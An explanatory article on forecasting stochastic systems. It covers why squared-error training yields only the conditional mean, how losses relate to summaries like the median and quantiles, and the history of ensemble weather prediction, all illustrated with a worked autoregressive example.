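# Forecasting Stochastic Systems: The Conditional Mean and the Full Conditional Distribution

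## What does it mean to forecast a system that is partly random?

Forecasting means working out the future state of a system from information about its present. For a solar eclipse, that information leads to one right answer, which astronomers publish centuries ahead. For tomorrow's rain, the eddies in a river, a share price or the number of patients who will come to a hospital tonight, the information is compatible with many futures, some more likely than others. Mathematicians call such systems stochastic.

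A forecast of a partly random system can take two forms. A point forecast gives a single value, such as 14 degrees at noon on Friday, or a single whole map if the state is the temperature at every place in a region. A distribution gives all the noon temperatures that could occur, with their probabilities. Many machine-learning forecasters are trained to minimize the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so they learn to predict the average of the possible futures, which need not look like any one of them.

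### Some terms from probability

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number a fair die will show. Its mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. For the die the mean is 3.5, which is not a possible roll. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, about 2.92 for the die, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.7. A quantity that is the sum of many small independent influences, like the error in a careful measurement, tends to follow the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

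A conditional distribution gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes once some information is known. If someone peeks at the die and reports an even number, then 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/3, the conditional mean is 4 and the conditional variance is 8/3. The conditional probability of a 4 is the probability that the roll is both 4 and even (1/6) divided by the probability that it is even (1/2). *Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Interpolants and Föllmer Processes* (Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines forecasting by the same division. It divides the joint distribution of a state and its successor by the distribution of the first state, and treats each draw from the result as one possible forecast.

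The transition is the conditional distribution of the next state given the current one. In snakes and ladders, the transition from square 20 gives each of six squares a one-in-six chance, regardless of how the player reached square 20. The game therefore has the Markov property, which means that, given the present state, knowing the past doesn't improve the forecast. A single photograph of a ball in mid-air lacks this property because it shows where the ball is but not whether it is rising or falling, which an earlier photograph would reveal.

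### A process with known answers

The running example is a single number that changes once per time step. Each new value is 0.9 times the last plus a random kick:

X(t+1) = 0.9 X(t) + e(t+1)

The kicks e are independent Gaussian random variables with mean 0 and variance 0.19. The process is Markov because each kick is independent of everything that came before. It could describe how far each day's temperature is from the seasonal normal, with most of today's difference carrying over to tomorrow and new weather adding a random change.

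Suppose the value now is x. After one step it is 0.9x + e₁. Applying the rule again gives 0.9(0.9x + e₁) + e₂, which is 0.81x + 0.9e₁ + e₂. After m steps:

X(m) = 0.9ᵐ x + 0.9ᵐ⁻¹ e₁ + … + 0.9 eₘ₋₁ + eₘ

The kicks average zero, so the conditional mean is 0.9ᵐ x. For the variance, x is a fixed number and contributes nothing. The kicks are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

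0.19 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81ᵐ⁻¹) = 0.19 × (1 − 0.81ᵐ) / (1 − 0.81) = 1 − 0.81ᵐ

The noise variance of 0.19 makes the fraction cancel neatly, which is the reason for choosing it. A sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so these two formulas describe the whole conditional distribution. From a start of x = 2 they give:

| Steps ahead (m) | Conditional mean | Conditional variance | Range that holds 95% of outcomes |
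|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 0.95 to 2.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.88 | −1.14 to 2.53 |
| Limit of large m | 0 | 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

The lead time is the number of steps ahead being forecast. At a lead time of 10, the single number with the lowest expected squared error is 0.70. The full distribution also gives two probabilities that can't be calculated from 0.70 alone: a 23% chance that the value will be below zero and an 8% chance that it will be above 2, where it started.

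A computer can approximate the same distribution without the algebra. It starts fifty copies of the process at 2, gives each its own random kicks, and feeds each result back into the rule as the next input. A forecast that feeds its own output back in is called a rollout, and the fifty values at step 10 form an ensemble. Their average will be near 0.70, typically within about 0.13 of it, and their spread (the standard deviation) will be near 0.94. Larger ensembles approximate the distribution more closely.

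If one copy runs for a million steps instead, a histogram of its values is close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Mathematicians call this long-run distribution the invariant measure, because another step leaves it unchanged (the variance stays at 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 = 1). For weather it is called the climatology. The climatology of noon temperatures in Rome in July, for example, is the distribution of temperatures recorded over many Julys. The last row of the table shows the long-run distribution too. At a long enough lead time, the start at 2 no longer matters, and even a perfect forecaster can offer only the climatology.

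Tippett and Chang (2003), in *Some theoretical considerations on predictability of linear stochastic dynamics*, measure predictability by the size of the prediction error relative to the observed variability. In the running example, this ratio is 1 − 0.81ᵐ for a forecast m steps ahead, because the long-run variance is 1. Ten steps ahead, the variance of outcomes around the conditional mean is 88% of what it would be without knowledge of the starting value.

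The continuous-time version of this process is named after Leonard Ornstein and George Uhlenbeck, who used it to describe the velocity of a small particle slowed by friction and jostled by molecules. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process drifts back towards its mean at a rate proportional to its distance from the mean, while noise continuously perturbs it. If the constant of proportionality is −ln 0.9 (about 0.105) per time step and the long-run variance is 1, the values at whole time steps follow the rule above exactly.

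### Where the randomness comes from

In the running example, all the uncertainty comes from noise in the dynamics. A forecaster who knows the rule and the current value exactly still faces a variance of 0.19 one step ahead. Whether the noise is fundamental hardly matters in practice. The molecules that jostle a particle obey physical laws, but tracking them is impractical, so forecasters model their combined effect as a random kick.

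Uncertainty also arises when the forecaster receives only part of the state, or receives it on a coarse grid. Spitzer, Abati and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations*. They simulated five physical systems, including turbulent flows and waves, on grids of up to 1024 by 1024 points, and gave the forecaster only the largest patterns, as 196 numbers for each field. They then added many different versions of the missing fine detail to one coarse picture and ran the simulator on each. The runs generally ended in different coarse pictures, although the simulator is deterministic. As Lorenz argued in 1969, when two states of a flow with many scales differ only in their smallest details, the difference spreads to ever larger scales until, after a finite time, the states are no more alike than two picked at random.

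Hidden detail also destroys the Markov property. The fine scales persist from one moment to the next, so an earlier coarse picture holds information about them that the current one lacks. For example, a balloon might drift in a wind that nobody can measure, equally likely to blow east or west at 1 km per hour all day. After ten hours the balloon is 10 km east or west of its start, so its position has a standard deviation of 10 km. A forecaster who guesses the wind afresh every hour from the balloon's position gets a standard deviation of only about 3.2 km, because the guesses partly cancel. Each hourly forecast is a correct conditional distribution, but the ten-hour forecast made by chaining them is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues show this with a solvable model in which a hidden Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous form of the running example, pushes the state that the forecaster receives.

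Chaos limits forecasts even without noise or hidden detail, because small errors in the starting state grow. If errors double every two days, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by only two days, so no realistic improvement in measurement extends it very far. Errors also grow faster from some states than from others. Tim Palmer, a physicist who helped build the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains why in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018). If a system in state X changes at the rate F(X), a small error in X grows at a rate that depends on the derivative of F, which varies with X when F is nonlinear. Palmer illustrates this with a model that Lorenz published in 1963, in which a tight cluster of runs stays together for a while from some starting points and spreads apart almost at once from others.

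The running example is linear, so an error in the starting value shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the conditional variance is the same whether the start is 2 or −5. Some physical systems behave the same way. Spitzer and colleagues found that a substance carried by a steady flow has a Gaussian forecast distribution whose variance does not depend on the starting state. In the atmosphere, by contrast, the amount of uncertainty depends on the starting state and has to be forecast too, and all three kinds of randomness act at once. Chen and colleagues argue that a distribution is the natural form of forecast if the dynamics are stochastic, the state is only partly observed or the measurements are noisy, and that most real systems of interest meet at least one of these conditions.

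### How weather forecasters came to issue distributions

In the 1960s several groups ran computer models of the atmosphere from slightly different starting states and watched the differences grow. They concluded that single forecasts could be useful for at least ten days, with a limit at about two weeks. In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), the American meteorologist Edward Epstein kept the laws of the atmosphere deterministic but made the starting state a probability distribution, because observations can never be exact or dense enough. Forecasting then meant computing how the distribution changes, using an equation that treats probability as a fluid flowing through the space of possible states, with its total amount unchanged. On a small set of equations, his approximate solutions had clearly smaller mean squared errors than ordinary single forecasts and included an estimate of their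 own uncertainty, but they needed far more computation.

The conference presentation *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (2014) explains that Epstein's method directly tracks the means, variances and covariances (measures of how variables vary together). In the running example, each step multiplies the mean by 0.9, and multiplies the variance by 0.81 and adds 0.19, so no simulated runs are needed. In a nonlinear system, the equation for the mean involves the variance, and the equation for the variance involves still higher moments, so the forecaster has to cut off the chain of equations at some point. Large models are also a problem, because a model with a million variables has about 500 billion variances and covariances. Palmer calls the method completely impracticable for real forecasting models.

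Forecasters could instead run the ordinary model several times from different starting states, which took less computation. Du et al. (1997) describe this method, ensemble forecasting, as a finite approximation to Epstein's, and credit Leith (1974) with an early demonstration that it beats a single run. In November 1985 the UK Met Office began issuing monthly forecasts from seven runs whose starting states were twelve hours apart. Palmer believes this was the first real-time system of its kind. Averaging the seven runs would have lowered the error, but it would also have filtered out the extreme events that users most need to hear about, so his team grouped the runs into weather patterns and gave each pattern a probability.

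For forecasts of a few days the idea met more resistance. Opponents argued that these forecasts lay inside the two-week limit, so the money should go into improving the single forecast. Palmer replies that the limit is only an average, and that on some days errors grow rapidly much sooner. His example is the storm that hit southern England in October 1987, which forecasters missed. Some researchers at the time hoped to predict how accurate each single forecast would be. Palmer argues that this would have helped little here, because a warning that the forecast of a fairly calm day might be badly wrong would not have warned people of hurricane-force gusts.

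ECMWF had issued single forecasts since 1979. According to ECMWF (2012), it produced its first operational ensemble on 24 November 1992, with 33 members and grid points roughly 210 km apart, and ran the system three times a week, out to ten days. The American national centre started its own ensemble at about the same time. When an ECMWF researcher added random noise to the starting state, the model's smoothing damped the noise and the runs hardly separated. ECMWF therefore computed the small disturbances that would grow fastest over the next two days and used those instead.

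When only the starting conditions varied, the ensemble members were too close together by day three in the tropics and by day seven elsewhere. The ensemble did not account for uncertainty in the model's approximate formulas for clouds, small-scale turbulence and other processes too fine for the grid. In 1998 ECMWF began to vary the combined effect of these formulas at random during each run. This added noise to the dynamics of a deterministic weather model, much like the kicks in the running example. Palmer reports that a refined version of the scheme improved probabilistic forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

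Ensembles are now standard. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive that has collected them for twenty years and holds forecasts from 13 global centres. In 2018 Palmer hoped that within 25 years the centres would drop the separate high-resolution single forecast that ran beside the ensemble. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF (2026) removed the duplication between that forecast and the ensemble's control, the member that starts from the unperturbed best estimate of the initial state. The same upgrade brought new versions of two machine-learning systems. AIFS Single gives one forecast, and AIFS ENS, a 51-member ensemble, makes global forecasts for the next 15 days four times a day.

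## Why does minimising squared error give the conditional mean and nothing more?

Suppose a forecaster must give a single number for the next value of the running example, which is now 2, and the forecast is scored by squared error. The possible next values have mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. A forecast of 1.8 has an expected squared error of 0.19, while a forecast of 2, which assumes no change, has an expected squared error of 0.23. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance from 2 to 1.8. For any system with finite variance, the expected squared error of a forecast is the conditional variance plus the squared distance from the forecast to the conditional mean. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast is the conditional mean, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

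### Splitting the error

Write x for the current state, Y for the future value, f(x) for the forecast, m(x) for the conditional mean and v(x) for the conditional variance. Adding and subtracting m(x) splits the miss into two parts:

Y − f(x) = (Y − m(x)) + (m(x) − f(x))

Squaring both sides gives:

(Y − f(x))² = (Y − m(x))² + 2(Y − m(x))(m(x) − f(x)) + (m(x) − f(x))²

Now average over all the futures that could follow x. The average of (Y − m(x))² is v(x), by the definition of variance. In the cross term, m(x) − f(x) is a fixed number for a given x, while Y − m(x) averages to zero because m(x) is the average of Y, so the cross term vanishes. Nothing in (m(x) − f(x))² is random, so averaging leaves it alone. For a given state x, then:

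expected squared error = v(x) + (f(x) − m(x))²

Averaging again, over all the states the system visits, gives the forecaster's overall error, which is the average conditional variance plus the average squared distance between the forecast and the conditional mean. The variance term does not depend on the forecast f, and the squared distance is never negative, so the error is smallest only when f(x) equals m(x) in every state that occurs.

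*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives the same derivation for vectors and calls the two parts the irreducible and the reducible error. For a weather map, the squared error is a sum over grid points, and the map with the lowest expected error has the conditional mean at every point.

*Lossless Compression* (2025) reaches the same result by differentiating the expected squared error with respect to the forecast. The derivative is −2(m(x) − f(x)), which is zero only when the forecast f(x) equals the conditional mean m(x). Networks train by gradient descent, adjusting their parameters in small steps down the slope of the loss. The variance does not appear in this slope, so on average the training steps depend only on how far the forecast is from the mean.

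Andreoletti (2026) gives a geometric explanation in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*. In this picture, every quantity that a forecaster could compute from the available data is a point on a flat surface, and the outcome is a point above it. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the foot of the perpendicular from the outcome to the surface, which is the conditional mean. The leftover error is uncorrelated with everything on the surface, so no further use of the same data can reduce it. If the target is a whole trajectory, the best forecast is the list of conditional means, one for each lead time.

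### Different systems with the same best forecaster

For a given x, the expected squared error is f(x)² − 2f(x)m(x) plus the average of Y², where f(x) is the forecast and m(x) is the conditional mean. The average of Y² does not depend on the forecast, so the distribution of outcomes affects the best choice of f(x) only through m(x). Replacing every outcome in an unlimited training set with its conditional mean would lower the loss by a constant and leave the best forecaster unchanged.

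The following three systems have the same conditional mean but different conditional distributions. The first is the running example, with Gaussian kicks of variance 0.19. The second follows the same rule without kicks, so each value is exactly 0.9 times the last. In the third, a fair coin decides whether the kick is +0.436 or −0.436, which also has variance 0.19. The best forecast of the next value under squared error is 0.9x in all three, so with unlimited data, a network trained on any of them would learn the same function. The lowest reachable loss is 0 for the system without kicks and 0.19 for the other two, so it does not distinguish Gaussian kicks from coin tosses.

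The best forecasts also vary less than the outcomes. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, start from the law of total variance, which states that the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the conditional mean across starting states plus the average conditional variance. Ten steps ahead in the running example, the outcome variance of 1 splits into 0.12 and 0.88, so the best forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.35, against 1 for the outcomes. Green and colleagues prove that such a shortfall appears whenever the future is uncertain given the past. It results from minimising squared error, so it would remain even with a perfect network and perfect training.

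### What a real model learns

The error decomposition still applies when a model can represent only some functions and has limited data. The average conditional variance is the same for every model, so the best model in a given class is the one with the smallest average squared distance from the conditional mean. Suppose the conditional mean is x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model can draw only straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and its average squared distance from the curve is 0.089. A larger network can remove this error, but it cannot reduce the variance of the outcomes around the curve.

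Limited data adds a further gap, because training minimizes the average error on the available examples instead of the true expected error. Andreoletti bounds this gap using Δ, the largest difference between training error and true error over all forecasters in the class. The trained model has the lowest training error in the class, so its true error can exceed that of the best forecaster in the class by at most 2Δ. If Δ shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the trained model's true error approaches the lowest in the class.

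Extra model capacity can increase forecast error when training data are limited. Andreoletti compares two forecasters of a price whose conditional mean is its current value. One multiplies the current price by a constant fitted to the data. The other finds the past window in the training set most like the present one and returns what followed it. If the noise variance averages σ² per step, the fitted constant's squared error per step is close to σ², with an excess inversely proportional to the number of training examples. The lookup's error is at least 2σ², because its forecast contains the old episode's noise, the outcome contains new noise, and the two variances add. In effect, the lookup returns one random draw from the possible futures. It returns the same draw whenever the same state recurs, so the extra variation in its forecasts doesn't measure the spread of those futures.

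Andreoletti then trained PatchTST, a transformer for time series, on 811 windows of the euro–dollar exchange rate, sampled every 30 seconds, to forecast the next 30 values. On test data, its average squared error was 1.71 times that of the fitted constant, and it had the larger error in more than 90% of windows. Larger versions did even worse in preliminary runs. Because a transformer is not a lookup table, this result is consistent with the theory but does not test its mechanism directly. It also covers only one architecture and one currency pair. Andreoletti expects added capacity to help with electricity demand or road traffic, where the conditional mean has a rich daily and weekly structure to learn.

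### Which loss gives which summary

Squared error is one of many losses, and the best point forecast depends on which loss is used. In the standard account, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) calls a loss consistent for a summary, such as the mean or the median, if reporting that summary of the true distribution always gives the lowest expected loss.

The median minimises expected absolute error. If 60% of the possible outcomes lie above the forecast, raising it slightly reduces the error in 60% of cases and increases it in 40%, so the expected error falls. It stops falling when half of the outcomes lie on each side of the forecast.

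If a forecast is penalised nine times as much for each degree too low as for each degree too high, the best forecast is the 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of outcomes fall below. In the running example, the 0.9 quantile ten steps from a start of 2 is 1.90.

The running example has a symmetric distribution, so its mean and median coincide and squared and absolute error give the same forecast. Gneiting simulated an asymmetric case, a volatile asset whose daily value is the square of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and a variance σ² that changes from day to day. A "statistician" who knows σ² forecasts the conditional mean, which is σ². An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute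 error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and by far the lowest absolute percentage error. When the absolute error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist had the lowest error. A forecaster who knows σ² and is told the loss in advance can do at least as well on average as all three under each loss, by giving a different number for each.

| Loss | Best single answer | Running example, ten steps from 2 | Gneiting's asset |
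|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.70 | σ² |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.70 | 0.455σ² |
| Absolute error, with forecasts that are too low costing nine times as much | 0.9 quantile | 1.90 | 2.71σ² |
| Absolute percentage error | A median weighted towards small values | Only for positive quantities | As close to 0 as possible |

The last row matters in business, where about half of respondents used absolute percentage error in surveys from 1995 and 2006 that Gneiting cites. This measure rewards forecasts that are much too low. Meteorologists mostly use squared error. Of the 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored point forecasts, 58 used it.

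The losses that lead to the mean form a single family. Pick a convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never dips below any of its tangent lines. The Bregman loss for φ is:

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

With φ(y) = y², the Bregman loss φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f) is the squared error (y − f)². For any convex φ, forecasting f instead of the conditional mean m raises the expected loss by φ(m) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(m − f). This is the height of the curve at m above its tangent line at f, so it is never negative. Gneiting presents a theorem that Leonard Savage proved in 1971: under mild smoothness conditions, the Bregman losses are the only ones for which the mean is always an optimal forecast. Squared error is the only Bregman loss, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the size of the error. Another Bregman loss, y/f − log(y/f) − 1, depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast and suits positive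 quantities of very different sizes. A perfect model gives the mean under any Bregman loss, but the choice of loss affects which errors in the mean are penalised most, and so what an imperfect model gets right.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology had asked its forecasters for a maximum temperature without specifying whether it wanted the mean, the median or another summary. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how a team there chose a loss based on which errors the public seemed to mind more. People seemed to prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. They also seemed to prefer an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. The team settled on the Huber loss, which grows with the square of errors up to 3°C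 and in proportion to larger ones. The forecast that minimises the expected Huber loss is a compromise between the median and the mean, and it doesn't depend on how far out the extreme outcomes lie.

Recent general-purpose forecasters are trained with different losses. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys nineteen large networks pretrained to forecast series from many fields. Fifteen have a disclosed forecasting loss. Of these, four, including Google's TimesFM, use squared error or a similar loss and so learn the mean. Six use quantile losses at several levels, which give the median and a coarse outline of the distribution. The other five fit a whole distribution.

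### Why no loss gives the variance alone

There are losses whose best answer is the mean, the median or any quantile, but none whose best answer is the variance. So no loss can train a network to output v(x) directly, in the way that squared error trains it to output m(x). A simple example with a coin toss proves this.

No loss L(r, y), for a reported number r and an outcome y, can make the variance the only best report for every distribution. Suppose one did. When the outcome is certain to be 0, or certain to be 1, the variance is 0, so r = 0 must be the only minimiser of both L(r, 0) and L(r, 1). If a fair coin decides between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the average of L(r, 0) and L(r, 1), so the best report is still 0, but the variance is 1/4.

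If the same answer is best for two distributions, it is also best for any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected losses. Kent Osband stated this rule in his 1985 thesis, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof. The mean satisfies this rule, since mixing two distributions with mean 3 gives another with mean 3. The variance does not, because the variance of a mixture also depends on how far apart the means are. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some loss has it as its only best answer. Satisfying Osband's rule does not guarantee this. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, point out that the mode, the most likely value, satisfies the rule but is not elicitable.

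*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) stresses that the proof needs a reasonably wide range of possible distributions. If every distribution has mean 0, for instance, the variance is the average of Y², so minimising squared error with Y² as the target gives the variance. This does not work when the conditional mean varies with the state.

Two outputs are enough to recover the variance, though. *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2021) reviews the general result that the average of any function of the outcome is elicitable, provided that the average exists. A network with two outputs, a and b, can therefore be trained to minimize the average of (a − Y)² + (b − Y²)². At the minimum, a is the mean of Y, b is the mean of Y², and b − a² is the variance. For a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, a and b are both 1/2, which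 gives the correct variance of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Frongillo and Kash show that a single output cannot recover the variance under a reasonable restriction on the summaries allowed, which excludes tricks such as packing an entire distribution into the digits of one number.

Another way to estimate the variance is to use two outcomes that followed from the same state. In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) observe that half the squared difference between two independent outcomes averages to the variance. Two tosses of the coin differ half of the time, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A single output trained with squared error to predict this quantity therefore learns the variance. Running a simulator twice from the same state gives such a pair, but the historical record of the atmosphere has only one future for each day, and no two days begin in the same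 state. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues suggest using outcomes from similar states instead, and give an example in which this works much better than fitting the averages of Y and Y² separately.

### Can the variance be read off the errors?

If a trained model has learned the conditional mean, its average squared error equals the average conditional variance, so measuring its errors would seem to give the variance as well as the mean.

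In the running example, the variance is the same in every state, so the average squared error of 0.88 at ten steps is also the variance of each individual forecast. In most systems, the variance changes with the state. If half of all days are calm, with a variance of 0.1, and half are unsettled, with a variance of 1.9, the average squared error is 1.0, just as it would be if every day had a variance of 1, so it can't be used to tell calm days from unsettled ones. The average squared error also includes any remaining error in the model's estimate of the mean, so on fresh data it tends to overstate the average variance. On the training data it can be far too low, because a network that has memorized its examples makes no errors on them.

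A better version of the objection uses the errors one at a time. A second model is trained, again by minimizing squared error, to predict the squared residual from the state x, where the residual is the difference between the outcome and the forecast. The best prediction is the conditional mean of the squared residual, which equals the conditional variance v(x) if the first model is right. Statisticians have used this method since at least the 1980s, and *Exponential Inequalities for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamic Systems* (2022) extends it to data in which successive values depend on one another, as in a forecasting record.

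Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, use neural networks for both regressions and prove bounds on the errors of each. They compute the residuals on fresh data, which avoids the problem of memorized examples. In their simulations and tests on real data, the method outperformed existing alternatives, including random forests. *Conditional Mean and Variance Estimation via k-NN Algorithm with Automated Variance Selection* (2024) averages similar past cases instead of using networks. Its variance estimate converges to the truth if its mean estimate does.

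If the first model's forecast is off by some amount in a given state, the second regression overstates the variance there by the square of that amount. The two-output method, which subtracts a² from b, is more sensitive to such errors. In the running example, one step ahead from a start of 2, the average of Y² is 3.43 and the squared mean is 3.24, so the variance is 0.19. If the estimated mean is 1% too high, the two-output method gives about 0.125, a third too low, while the second regression gives 0.1903.

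Squared residuals are noisy targets for estimating the variance. For Gaussian outcomes, estimating the variance in one state to within about 10% takes around 200 examples from that state or similar ones. If the conditional mean is a rough function of the state, residuals from the best available estimate of the mean are a poor basis for estimating the variance, according to a finding cited in *Exponential Inequalities for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamic Systems*. Simple regressions on squared residuals can also return a negative variance, which *Dynamic Modeling of Sparse Longitudinal Data and Functional Snippets* (2023) replaces with zero when fitting random processes to short stretches of data.

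As the objection says, squared error can recover the variance through a second regression on a new target, but this still gives only a mean and a variance for each state. In the coin-toss version of the running example, a start of 2 leads to either 1.36 or 2.24. In the Gaussian version, about 35% of outcomes fall within 0.2 of 1.8, where the coin-toss version never lands. Yet both regressions give the same results for the two systems. A forecaster can turn the mean and variance into a full distribution by assuming a Gaussian shape, but that shape would be wrong for the coin-toss system. Many models make this assumption by fitting both numbers at once with a Gaussian likelihood, and Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, describe such assumptions as still widespread. More regressions, on the cubes of the residuals or on whether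 the outcome exceeds some threshold, would each add one more fact about the distribution. Proper scores instead grade the whole distribution at once.

When a forecast has more than one coordinate, the conditional distribution also describes how the errors vary together. Suppose the forecasts for two towns each have an error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The error in their average temperature has a standard deviation of 2 if the two errors are always equal, 1.4 if they are independent, and 0 if they are always opposite. A second regression for each town gives a standard deviation of 2 in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a model has to predict the product of the two residuals, whose conditional mean is the covariance. Errors at two lead times of a single series can also be correlated. In the running example, the errors one and two steps ahead have a covariance of 0.171, because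 nine-tenths of the first kick carries over.

The number of pairwise products grows quickly with the number of series. The 1,000 US stocks whose hourly returns Wan and colleagues forecast form 499,500 pairs. In their survey, none of the eighteen training objectives they could trace has a term involving two series together. Even a model that fits a full distribution for each stock therefore learns nothing from its loss about whether two stocks tend to fall on the same day.

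## When is the conditional mean enough, and when does it mislead?

Minimising squared error gives only the mean of the future value, which is enough for many decisions. Suppose a haulier must choose today between two routes for tomorrow. The short route has a £25 toll. The long one has no toll but takes 20 litres more diesel, at a price not yet known. The long route costs 20 × (price) − 25 more than the short one, so on average it costs 20 × (mean price) − 25 more. At a mean price of £1.40 a litre, the short route is £3 cheaper on average, whether the price is nearly certain or could swing by 30p either way. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) gives the general rule that if the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity, a decision-maker who wants the lowest average cost can replace the distribution with a point estimate.

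The conditional mean is also enough when the loss is quadratic. If action z incurs a loss of (z − Y)² when the outcome is Y, the expected loss is the squared distance between z and the conditional mean, plus the conditional variance of Y. The variance doesn't depend on z, so the conditional mean minimizes the expected loss.

### Acting on the mean as if it were certain

The same reasoning applies to systems that someone steers. Suppose an operator can push the running example, so that the next value is 0.9 times the last, plus a push u, plus the random kick. The operator wants to keep the value near 0 with gentle pushes, so the penalty for each step is the square of the next value plus the square of the push. From a start of 2, the expected penalty is (1.8 + u)² + 0.19 + u², which is smallest at u = −0.9, where it equals 1.81. Without the kicks, the best push would still be −0.9, and the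 penalty would be 1.62.

The operator may not know the current value exactly either. If that value has mean 2 and variance 0.5, the expected cost rises by 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.4, but the best push is still −0.9. The same argument applies at each step of a longer problem, because the lowest achievable future cost from any state is a multiple of the squared state plus a constant.

Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes it as solving a stochastic problem by solving a deterministic one, with every random variable set to its expected value. The paper credits Herbert Simon with discovering it in 1956 for linear systems with quadratic costs and additive noise.

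Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, proves the result for a controller that receives only noisy measurements of the state. The proof splits the expected cost into a part that no controller can change and the average squared gap between the action taken and the ideal action for the true state. The controller minimizes this average by taking the action that would be ideal for the conditional mean of the state, given the measurements so far. The proof relies on the controller's past actions being known, so that their effects cancel out of the estimation error and no action changes how uncertain the estimate is.

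Lee assumes Gaussian noise, so the Kalman filter, which corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement, gives the exact conditional mean. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the result to a broad class of other noises, using the conditional mean in place of the Kalman estimate.

Uncertainty still makes the outcome worse even when it does not change the best action. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) cites a 1999 study in which Peersman and Smets derived the best interest-rate rule for a model of the euro-area economy. When they added noise to the measured state of the economy, the best rule stayed the same, except that it responded to estimates of that state. The loss, however, rose from 1.03 to 1.60. A central bank using that model could set rates from the means alone, but it would need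 the variance to know how far inflation and output were likely to stray from them.

### Other cases where a point forecast is enough

In the running example, the noise is Gaussian with a known, constant variance, so the mean determines the rest of the distribution. A forecaster who predicts a mean of 0.70 ten steps ahead needs only the variance, which is 0.88 for every starting state, to calculate the probability of any event at that lead time. The same is true for the substance carried by a steady flow in Spitzer and colleagues' work, so a network trained on squared error, plus one measured variance per lead time, would give the full conditional distribution there.

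The conditional mean also loses little when the noise is small over the lead time. If the kicks had a hundredth of their current variance, outcomes ten steps from a start of 2 would have a standard deviation of 0.09. The mean would then be enough for almost any practical question, unless the answer depended on a threshold between about 0.5 and 0.9. How small the noise must be depends on the decision and the lead time, because variance builds up with each step.

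A point forecast also takes less computing and storage. An ensemble of 51 members, the size ECMWF uses, takes 51 model runs and 51 times the storage. A single number is also easier to print on a weather page or enter in a budget. Gneiting, who argues that forecasts ought to be distributions, lists communication, reporting requirements, market mechanisms and tradition among the reasons people still ask for single values.

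### Thresholds and lopsided costs

Suppose the running example represents temperature relative to normal, and a shipment of medicine leaves in ten days. The medicine will spoil if the value that day is above 1.5. Refrigeration costs £100, and a spoiled load costs £1,000. Today's value is 2, so the conditional mean for departure day is 0.70. A shipper who has only that number will probably skip refrigeration, because 0.70 is well below the limit. But the chance of exceeding 1.5 is about 19.6%, so the expected loss without refrigeration is about £196, almost twice the cost of refrigeration. In what Taggart calls the classical simple cost–loss model, protection is worth buying if the probability of the event exceeds the cost divided by the loss, which is 10% here.

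An average variance can also mislead the shipper. Suppose the mean is still 0.70 and the limit 1.5, but the days are again a mix, half calm with a variance of 0.1 and half unsettled with a variance of 1.9. The chance of exceeding the limit is 0.6% on calm days and 28% on unsettled ones. A shipper who uses the average variance of 1 calculates a 21% chance every day and so always refrigerates, at £100 a day. A shipper who knows which days are unsettled refrigerates only on those days, which lowers the average cost to about £53 a day, including the rare spoiled load on a calm day.

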